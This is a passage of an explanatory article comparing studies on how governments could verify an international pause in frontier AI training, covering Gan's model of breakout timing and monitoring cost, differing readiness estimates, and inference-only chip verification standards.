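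Slow responses shorten the agreement. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The agreement also lasts only until month 10.9 if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six. A limit on making or buying new chips would help by slowing this growth, and Baker and colleagues mention such rules as a costly way to keep verification workable for longer.

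### The assumptions behind the dates

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and describes the dates as conditional results, not forecasts. The results depend on several other assumptions too.

An agreement at the baseline cost depends on the follower having much less computing power than the leader. A follower six months behind but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at that cost. Halving the cost would make one possible. The gap in computing power between the United States and China therefore matters, and outsiders can only estimate it.

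The model also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing capacity shortens that window too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader, even though in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. That success would matter only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

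The result also depends heavily on how dangerous both countries believe a race would be. If they believed that racing carried the 80 percent chance of catastrophe found in Gan's simulation, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research would make the threat believable by month 6.1, but the agreement would work only until month 10.4. If they believed the chance was 28 percent, cooperation would be worth less and the agreement would fail almost immediately.

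The model counts monitoring as an expense but leaves out false findings and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Adding either would probably make agreements harder. But countries that expected to renew the agreement many times might be more willing to keep it. These omissions make the dates poor predictions, though the reason for the shrinking window seems sound. A pause that lets computing capacity grow will need faster detection or cheaper monitoring each year. Gan's baseline falls well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which the model was partly meant to test.

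### Why estimates of readiness differ

Harack and colleagues found that governments could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, though not the kind that would support a pause. The table gives their judgements on six examples.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
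| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits exist because a state that shares chips or knowledge has to accept that the recipient may misuse them. Regulating data centres would require special monitoring hardware at each site and a shared data centre that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues think this could take only a few years.

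Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. One reason for caution is that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If AI chips had a similar flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Human sources could start work much sooner, though Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear.

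In their AI Frontiers essay on whole-lab inspection, Choussat and Khoja say that human inspectors could robustly verify a slowdown now. But they agree with the other two assessments that equipment able to protect secrets and resist a determined state was not ready when all three were written.

Much of the disagreement is about what the inspected state must be allowed to keep secret. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work without exposing it. A government that accepts the exposure of whole-lab inspection can begin verification sooner.

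How much detection is enough also depends on the limit being enforced. Baker and colleagues studied projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that devices outside the chip may miss a small share of a data centre's work. That may be acceptable if the limit on training compute is high, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can reach in about three days, the missed work could include a complete violation.

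People also differ about how much confidence to demand. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to verify that chips are doing only inference. To be confident that this would substantially slow training, its author wants at least one of three things:

- proof of work or memory use that accounts for more than 95 percent of computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
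- enough repetition of outputs to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. The standards are much stricter than Gan's 32 percent, but they concern the accuracy of instruments rather than the chance of detecting a breakout. A government could accept a one-in-three chance of detection if that deterred its rival, and still want very accurate instruments so that it could trust their readings.

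Some of the disagreement is about facts. Choussat and Khoja believe that chip records, satellites and electricity data would make a secret project hard to hide, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a careful state could evade them. Searches so far have not settled this, because most were for data centres whose owners weren't trying to hide them.

Choussat and Khoja also expect inspectors alone to support a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better equipment. In Gan's baseline, enough monitoring becomes too expensive after about a year and a half. If inspectors cost as much as in that baseline and computing capacity keeps growing, governments would need cheaper tools sooner than Harack and colleagues expect them to be available.
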